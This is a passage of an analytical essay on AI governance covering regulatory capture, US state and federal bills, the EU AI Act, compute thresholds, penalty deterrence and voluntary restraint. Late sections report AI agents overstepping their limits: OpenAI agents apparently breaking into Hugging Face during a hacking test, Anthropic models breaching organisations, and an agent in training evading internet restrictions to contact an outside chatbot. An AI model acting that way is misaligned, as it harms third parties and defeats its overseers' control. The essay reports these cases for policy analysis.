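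Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for regulatory capture in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection compiled by experts and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Two people read each article, marked any of 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and private meetings to breaking existing laws, and resolved disagreements by discussion. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none.

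These numbers depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Before discussion, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35. One of the most frequent mechanisms was disregard for existing laws, such as copyright, but a company can break copyright law without influencing anyone who writes rules. The list also includes governments adopting the industry's framing, so an official who sincerely believes that regulation slows innovation can add to the count. Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure the extent of capture or its causes.

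Neither method can show that a company caused a policy. Suppose a minister meets a developer on Monday and deletes an audit requirement on Friday. An expert may remember the meeting, and someone coding the news report would count it as an instance of influence, but the minister may have decided a week earlier because the treasury objected to the cost. Dahl's subtraction needs an estimate of how often the same policy follows when companies do nothing, and neither study has one. Dated drafts would be better evidence, as would a comparison of similar legislatures that faced different amounts of lobbying.

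### Who weakened which rule

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans, undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down. These duties would have applied above a training-compute threshold, meaning a set number of operations used in training, of 10²⁶. OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic obtained amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

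Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting in his veto message that the bill singled out large models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That was probably not his whole reason, because a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, with the same training-compute threshold. Newsom may have listened to the companies, or he may have worried, without any lobbying, about a state economy that depends on them. The political scientist Charles Lindblom would count that worry as a form of business power too.

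Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt mainly with discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were not the only reason for the retreat, since Polis had already asked for changes when he signed the original act.

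The White House intervened in Utah against HB 286, a bill proposed by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate, while *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew it. He plans to bring it back. The letter came from federal officials carrying out a policy that President Trump had already announced, though companies may have lobbied the White House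 beforehand.

That policy is Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025. It directs the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it withholds some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws are "onerous". Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law, but this normally takes a statute or a valid federal regulation. The order therefore cannot repeal a state law and has to work through lawsuits and money. Trump argues for light regulation because strict rules would let China catch up, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

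The European Union postponed duties it had already enacted. Under its AI Act, most rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, would have applied from August 2026. An amending law moved them to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including ASML, Mistral and Airbus, had publicly asked for a two-year pause, and most of the duties were eventually delayed by 16 months. The European Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and the standards were indeed late.

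In California, Colorado and Brussels, the outcome was close to what some companies had asked for, but the officials who decided also had their own reasons. When a president and his donors want the same thing, we cannot tell from the result which of them is in charge. Cases where the government acts against a large company are more informative. The administration that fought Utah's bill also ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its two most advanced models, so it does not simply do what AI companies want, though it may still favour some of them over others.

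### The fight over a federal law

Congress has argued as much about who may regulate AI as about what the rules should be. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against the suspension.

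On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators had their own draft, which would also override state laws but let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

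On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would override most of the state laws that the FRONTIER Act would, but evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the draft became law and proved too lax, only Congress could tighten it. Hashim credits it with better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI-run research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised a revision.

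The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand. If the federal rule gave developers 15 days to report an incident, the original version would block a new state law requiring a report within three days. The revised version would allow that law but override one allowing 30 days. Some comparisons will be harder. If a state demanded faster reports about fewer kinds of incident, somebody would have to decide whether its law was stricter. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the beginning of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the outgoing Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

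On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors. The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. InfoCom reports that Amodei also wants states to remain free to adopt stricter rules and companies to stay liable for harm even if they comply.

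*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Some legislators consider them far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

The leading House bill moved away from the industry on preemption, and Anthropic's public position moved towards its critics in about six weeks. Based on the overshadowing argument, we would have expected the bills to move towards the companies over these months. However, an essay commits Anthropic to less than a bill does, so the wording its lobbyists send to the new Congress will be better evidence of what it wants.

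### Who could stop a model

The proposals differ most on who could stop a dangerous model and what they would have to show first. Funding for evaluators has received less attention, so the payers listed in the table are inferences. When a law requires an audit but provides no public money for it, the audited company normally pays.

| Proposal | Who may block a model | On what showing | Who evaluates, and who probably pays |
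|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | States keep what power they have; the main federal duties are audits and reports | Whatever the state's own law requires | Outside evaluators who meet federal requirements; the developer |
| Anthropic's draft, October | A federal judge in Washington, only at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Outside evaluators who certify themselves; the developer |
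| Amodei's principles, November | The government, through a defined administrative process | An unacceptable risk to the public | Agencies, with public money; licensed organisations, with developers' fees |

The details of the October draft come from Hashim and a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

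Suppose evaluators think there is a 5% chance that a new model will enable a cyberattack costing $2 billion within three months, so the expected damage is $100 million. If blocking the model for those months would cost its developer $300 million, a judge who compares the two figures may refuse to block it, even though the possible damage is well above the draft's threshold. An official applying Amodei's November standard could decide that a 5% chance of such an attack is unacceptable however much the developer would lose. That official could also more easily make a mistake, or punish a company for other reasons.

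The June order gave Anthropic reason to fear that kind of discretion. Under the October draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge before suspending the models, and no other federal agency could have suspended them. A court hearing protects a company that an official dislikes, whether that company is Anthropic or a competitor. But it also delays the suspension, which matters most when the danger is real.

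Amodei had also taken a different public position before the draft. In June he called for mandatory testing and for the government to be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The November principles return to that position and extend it to training and internal use, so a government could stop a model before anyone outside the company has access to it.

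Who pays the evaluator affects how far any of these tests can be trusted. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A developer that pays its evaluator can hire a more lenient one next year. Licensing helps if a regulator can revoke the licence of an evaluator who misses obvious dangers. Funding audits through a levy on developers, with a public body choosing the evaluator, would remove more of the incentive to be lenient, but the public body would have to be competent and hard to influence.

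### What the industry lost

Technology companies have lost several open contests over AI legislation. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier developers. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The association's economist counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Companies may have softened some of these laws before they passed, but they did not get the single lenient national standard many of them wanted.

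AI companies, executives and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, on both sides of the fight over regulation. Leading the Future, a funding network that wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has money from Anthropic and Amodei, says it spent more than $63 million. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still undecided, as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First.

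Leading the Future's record looks better, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. If its money raises a candidate's chance of winning from 98% to 99%, the network can count a victory it did little to bring about. The money may still earn the legislator's gratitude. Public First's winners include Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original law.

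The two groups opposed each other most clearly in June, in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost even though Public First spent more, so the size of the two groups' budgets cannot explain his defeat.

In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite support from the anti-regulation side worth $4.1 million, according to NDTV Profit, or $4.8 million, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning. Her figures combine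 the two industries, and the cryptocurrency group Fairshake alone spent $166 million, so they are weak evidence about the effect of AI money alone.

Voters had other reasons to turn against the Republicans, whom many of these donors supported. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Miller and colleagues report that both AI networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections. The November elections were therefore a weak test of what AI companies' money can buy, but they did show that a great deal of technology money can fail when voters are paying attention, much as Culpepper's work on quiet politics would suggest.

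In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But a legislator might satisfy many of these voters with a rule on data centres, without regulating frontier developers.

The new Congress will still face Trump's veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 and 56 seats, so they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto any AI regulation and thinks a veto-proof bipartisan majority is unlikely (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The 99–1 vote shows that Republicans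 will sometimes defend state laws, but keeping states' existing powers is an easier vote than creating a new federal regulator.

If a veto stops a federal law, companies that oppose regulation will benefit, but the veto will be poor evidence that actual power defeats formal rules. Vetoing a bill is a formal power, and a president who dislikes regulation can use it without help from companies. The veto would support the overshadowing argument only with evidence that he would have signed the bill if the companies had stayed out.

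### Why a company asks for regulation

Amodei acknowledges in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for advocating rules. Some of the accusers are companies that would prefer fewer rules, and Wei and colleagues doubt that such accusations are sincere when they suit the accuser's interests.

A company that sincerely fears its own technology has a good reason to want a law, because if it slows down alone, a less careful competitor may take its customers and build the dangerous model anyway. Amodei makes this argument, writing that one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January. It says it did this to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). A delay of at least six weeks is expensive in this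 industry if the company was otherwise ready to start, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it was.

The same proposals could also protect Anthropic from rivals. It already has in-house evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that has none. Amodei wants tighter export controls and measures against distillation, which would hurt Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic. There is less reason to suspect Anthropic of trying to keep start-ups out, as large developers often are, because the framework behind the October draft applies duties only to developers of very large models that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

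Hashim quotes a third explanation for the October draft from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who suggests that Anthropic feared a government that might enforce rules against it more than one too weak to enforce them against everyone. This would explain the judge and the ban on action by other agencies better than sincere concern about dangerous models or protection from rivals would.

Choices that would help the public but hurt the company, or the reverse, can help separate these motives. *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, reports that Amodei considered two ways to limit the pace of progress, a cap on the compute used for AI research and a ban on models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety measures. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably used more compute than Anthropic, so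 a cap would likely have constrained them first, though Anthropic has rented much more compute since then. Amodei prefers the ban because it rewards work on safety. His preference counts slightly against the rivalry explanation, but a company that believes it is the best at safety would expect to meet the safety requirements before its competitors do.

The drafts a company privately sends to legislators are better evidence of the rules it wants than the essays it publishes. If the drafts regularly propose weaker rules than the essays, the essays deserve less trust. The October leak is one such case, but it cannot show whether Anthropic is better or worse than the other large developers, because nobody has published comparable drafts from them. A law requiring companies to disclose the bill text they send to Congress would make the comparison possible.

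Companies and investors that oppose regulation should face the same test. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and it may sincerely believe that audits would crush them, even if it also expects to profit from lighter rules. If harm to start-ups is its real objection, it should support a bill that exempts small developers, or at least not oppose it. An investor who fights such a bill just as hard must have another reason.

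## Safety laws for frontier developers and voluntary commitments

A developer that fails to stop a bill may still find the resulting law easy to comply with. By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had enacted safety rules for developers of frontier models. Each uses compute to determine which developers have the heaviest duties, but none limits how much compute a developer may use.

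### Why compute gives the law a handle

A regulator could try to control AI through the compute, data, algorithms or talent that go into a model. Sastry and colleagues compare these inputs on how easy they are to detect, withhold and measure, and on how few suppliers they have. Compute rates high on all four. Data is hard to detect and comes from too many sources, algorithms are hard to detect or withhold, and talent is hard to measure. The finished model is also hard to detect because it is only a file.

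Officials looking for the largest training runs can start with data centres, because in 2023 the world had only about 140 of the size class used to train GPT-4. Algorithms are much harder to control. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Sastry and colleagues think regulating only the use of finished models would not be enough. Running one copy of a model takes little compute, so nobody could find every copy of a model that had been stolen or published. A regulator has a better chance during training, when the developer needs thousands of chips.

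The concentration that makes a few companies powerful also makes them easier to regulate. The five developers whose compute Epoch AI estimated were using about 38% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and a small agency could keep an inspector in each. If every developer has a 1% chance of secretly breaking a rule in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is about 5% with five developers and over 99% with 500.

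Dispersing compute gives more people a say in how AI develops, but it makes any single rule harder to enforce. A regulator that finds it easier to monitor a few companies therefore has a reason not to want more of them.

Sastry and colleagues also distinguish two ways a regulator can use measurement. It can measure hardware in order to ration it or monitor who uses it, or it can use the number of operations in a training run to identify models for special treatment, without regulating the hardware. All four laws take the second approach, and none lets a regulator order a cloud company to cut off a developer.

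### What the four laws require

The EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the European Commission. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category.

The three state laws are very similar. All define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The table summarises the duties they impose, based on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315.

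| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the main duties | Providers of such models on the EU market | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit |
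| Who can stop a model | The European Commission | Nobody under this law | Nobody on safety grounds | Nobody on safety grounds |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |

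New York and Illinois forbid a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which lists owners, addresses and contacts. A developer that fails to file the statement risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Filing on time satisfies this condition regardless of how dangerous the model is.

The European Commission has a more serious power under Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine, which Article 101 caps at 3%, like the other fines.

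### Scale, conduct and secrecy

None of these laws limits how large a model a developer may train. The EU law requires providers to reduce systemic risks whether or not they have promised to. The state laws mainly require disclosure, although one clause also requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes.

That clause makes a company's own promises enforceable. If a developer writes that it will not release a model before outside experts have tested whether it can help with biological weapons, and then skips the tests, California's attorney general can sue. If the developer writes only that it will "consider" outside testing, the attorney general has much less to enforce. The developer can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers therefore have an incentive to make vague promises,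 unless customers or officials penalize them for doing so.

The duty to publish a framework changes little for the leading developers. According to the findings in both the California and New York laws, major developers had already adopted the practice voluntarily. In Dahl's terms, the duty has an M close to zero for those companies, though it may have a larger effect on a newcomer or on a company that would otherwise have stopped publishing.

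Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which outsiders could not otherwise study. California protects employees who report dangers and lets them sue over retaliation, as Wilson Sonsini notes. But much of this information goes only to officials. Legislators removed the internal-use assessments from public disclosure during SB 53's passage, according to a California Legislature analysis. The public will get anonymised summaries of incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

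Illinois adds the strongest check on what developers say about themselves. From 2028, an auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days. However, because the audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, an auditor could give a clean report to a developer that has faithfully followed a weak framework.

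### How a threshold decays

A training-compute threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with less. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, close to the estimate of 2.8 in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

C(t) = 10²⁶ / 3^t

operations after t years. That is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. By then a developer could build an equally capable model without reaching even the EU's lower threshold. The true rate is uncertain, and over the range of Ho and colleagues' estimates, the figure after three years could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10²⁵ down to 6.7 × 10²³.

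The threshold also covers more models as training runs grow. A handful exceeded 10²⁶ operations in 2026, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The revenue test in the state laws exempts most small companies from the main duties.

No single adjustment solves both problems. Legislators would have to divide the threshold by three every year to keep covering the same capability, but raise it as fast as the largest training runs grow to cover only the newest frontier models. If those runs grow fourfold a year, the threshold after three years would be 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations under the first policy and 6.4 × 10²⁷ under the second, about 1,700 times as high.

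California leans towards rules that follow the frontier. Each year, beginning by 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53 so that they apply to models and developers at the frontier, though the legislature would still have to act on the advice. SB 53 states that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. That is a large gap for dangers such as step-by-step help with a weapon, which a model can provide once it is capable enough, even if it is behind the frontier.

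Sara Hooker, who led research at a lab run by the AI developer Cohere, doubts that compute was ever a good guide to risk. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and capability is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, further training and access to tools can all improve a model with little extra compute. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that overtook the 180-billion-parameter Falcon 180B within about a year.

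The difference in compute was smaller than the 22-fold difference in size suggests. Llama 3 8B was trained on much more text, so by the usual approximation it took about a fifth of Falcon's training compute. The example still shows that a smaller training run can produce a better model. Hooker recommends thresholds that are adjusted as the population of models changes, combined with other measures of risk.

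Heim and Koessler accept many of these limits in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) but defend the threshold as a first filter. A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts, officials can check the figure fairly easily, and most small developers fall below the threshold because large runs are expensive. They argue that the threshold should only pick out models for closer examination, and that the results of that examination should determine which safeguards a model needs.

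This answers the objection that the threshold catches harmless models, since the developer of such a model has to do little beyond some testing. It does less to address dangerous models that fall below the threshold. The EU law comes closer to this design than the American state laws do, because the Commission can evaluate a model itself, accept evidence that a large one is harmless, and designate a smaller one as a systemic risk. Under the state laws, a developer that crosses the threshold mainly has to report more.

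Another difficulty is that the state laws do not count inference, the compute used to run a model, even though a developer can often get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. The laws count the original training run and later fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error.

Adding inference to the count would not help much. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each word or fragment it writes, so that an answer of 1,000 fragments takes 2 × 10¹⁴. Reasoning through 100,000 fragments takes a hundred times as much, 2 × 10¹⁶, and may produce a far better result, but it would take five billion such answers to reach 10²⁶ operations. A law that counted total inference would identify the most popular models, which are not necessarily the most dangerous. Sastry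 and colleagues also expect compute to be a weaker tool against small-scale use than against training.

### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where F is the penalty, p the chance of having to pay it and G the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a developer has a yearly turnover of $65 billion and can gain $500 million by releasing a model a month early, without tests that it promised to run.

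The EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.95 billion, so it deters this developer if the chance of paying it is above about 26%. The developer pays only if the Commission discovers the breach and proves that it was intentional or negligent, as the law requires. If the chance of discovery is 40% and the chance of then proving the case is 50%, the combined chance is 20%. The expected fine is then $390 million, and the release is still profitable.

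A California penalty of $1 million is 0.0015% of the same turnover, or about eight minutes' worth. A developer certain to pay it would still gain $499 million. In New York or Illinois, the attorney general would have to prove 168 separate violations for the penalties to exceed the gain. A court might count a long breach as many violations, but the statutes contain no rule for counting them.

State penalties are better suited to paperwork violations. If a developer saves $200,000 by not writing a required report, a 30% chance of paying $1 million is enough to deter it. But the same $1 million limit applies when a developer breaks its own framework, where the gain may be thousands of times larger.

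Legislators reduced the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million, and New York's amendment reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even $30 million is under 0.05% of a $65 billion turnover, so these cuts matter less than they seem to. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have allowed larger penalties of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If the training compute cost $1 billion, the first penalty could have reached $100 million.

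The EU fine is also weaker against fast-growing companies, because its maximum depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was about $4.5 billion, so its maximum EU fine in 2026 was around $135 million, even though its annualised revenue had reached $30 billion by the end of March.

Companies have other reasons to comply. A finding that a developer lied about safety could drive away customers and help injured people sue it. If those losses came to $3 billion, a state case with a 20% chance of success would deter the early release in the example. The small statutory penalty would then deter mainly because seeking it brings the facts to court. But customers and courts may not react if the breach harmed nobody.

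### Enforcement so far

New York and Illinois could not enforce their laws in 2026 because neither took effect before 2027. California's law, SB 53, had been in force for eleven months by the beginning of December. In February, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cyber risk. The company said it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were required only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

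A private group's allegation does not prove a breach, and only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty. But the dispute shows that what the law can enforce depends heavily on wording the developer chose. If OpenAI's reading is right, it promised less than some readers had believed, and the law could enforce only that narrower promise.

An attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July exposed a different gap. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably broken into the platform during a test of their hacking skills. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", but most of its categories involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially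 greater catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the July attack fell outside this definition because nobody was hurt and it began in a test. The state could answer that the test was for hacking, not deception. An earlier draft would have left less to argue about, because legislators later limited certain categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

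EU enforcement is also at an early stage. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information from a provider. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may start a structured dialogue with the provider first. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine. These powers took effect only in August 2026, and the Commission does not have to publish its requests, so four months without a public case is weak evidence of inaction. The Commission took about two years to investigate and fine the social network X under another EU law.

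Developers have at least changed their documentation. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, which describes one way to comply with the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it. Signatories agree to send the AI Office safety reports on their most capable models, which gives officials information they did not have before.

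It is harder to tell whether these laws have changed any model. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported, and it passed the House 110 to 0. The companies may have wanted their competitors to accept the same duties, or they may have expected to change little to comply. Better evidence that the laws have an effect would be a developer delaying a release because its auditor or an official objected.

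### Restraint without legal force

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety plan from 2023, used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

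The condition reflects the risk of slowing down alone, but if two developers are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause. The promise therefore doesn't apply when competition is closest, which is probably when developers are most tempted to cut corners. A law requiring both to pause would remove that excuse, at least for the developers it could reach.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made the change, but it did not protect the pledge. Anthropic had kept its voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance framework. Even if the pledge had been in that framework, the company could have removed it by publishing the new version and the reasons for the change.

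The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further than Anthropic's policy in covering several competitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, so a company that hires a lenient auditor or none at all risks mainly embarrassment and the president's displeasure. Illinois will also require an outside audit, and a developer that skips it can face a penalty, however small.

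Companies' record on earlier White House commitments gives some idea of what to expect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises made from 2023 onwards. The average company earned about half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. The scores rest on what companies disclosed, so a company with good security that said nothing about it would also score badly. They still show that companies making the same kind of promise can behave very differently in what they do publicly.

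The pauses of 2026 are stronger evidence that companies sometimes restrain themselves, because the companies gave up time and computing capacity. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After finding that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

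No safety statute required OpenAI to go further, but it did so after 20 September, when an agent in training got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal.

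These decisions contradict the strongest version of the overshadowing argument, that powerful companies never give up anything the law cannot take from them. They also show that competition does not prevent every pause, since OpenAI stopped work while its rivals were close behind. But the best-documented pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came after their models got out of control. A developer whose agents attack other companies faces lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps new legislation, so it has good reasons to stop even if it doesn't care about the public. A model that works as its developer intends, earns billions and harms people who are not its customers would be a much harder test of voluntary restraint.

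OpenAI risked little of its lead by pausing for two weeks, because the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by several months. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it lifted the hold on its largest training run. The September pause was broader and had no fixed end. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and left that judgement to itself.

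## Export controls on chips and on models

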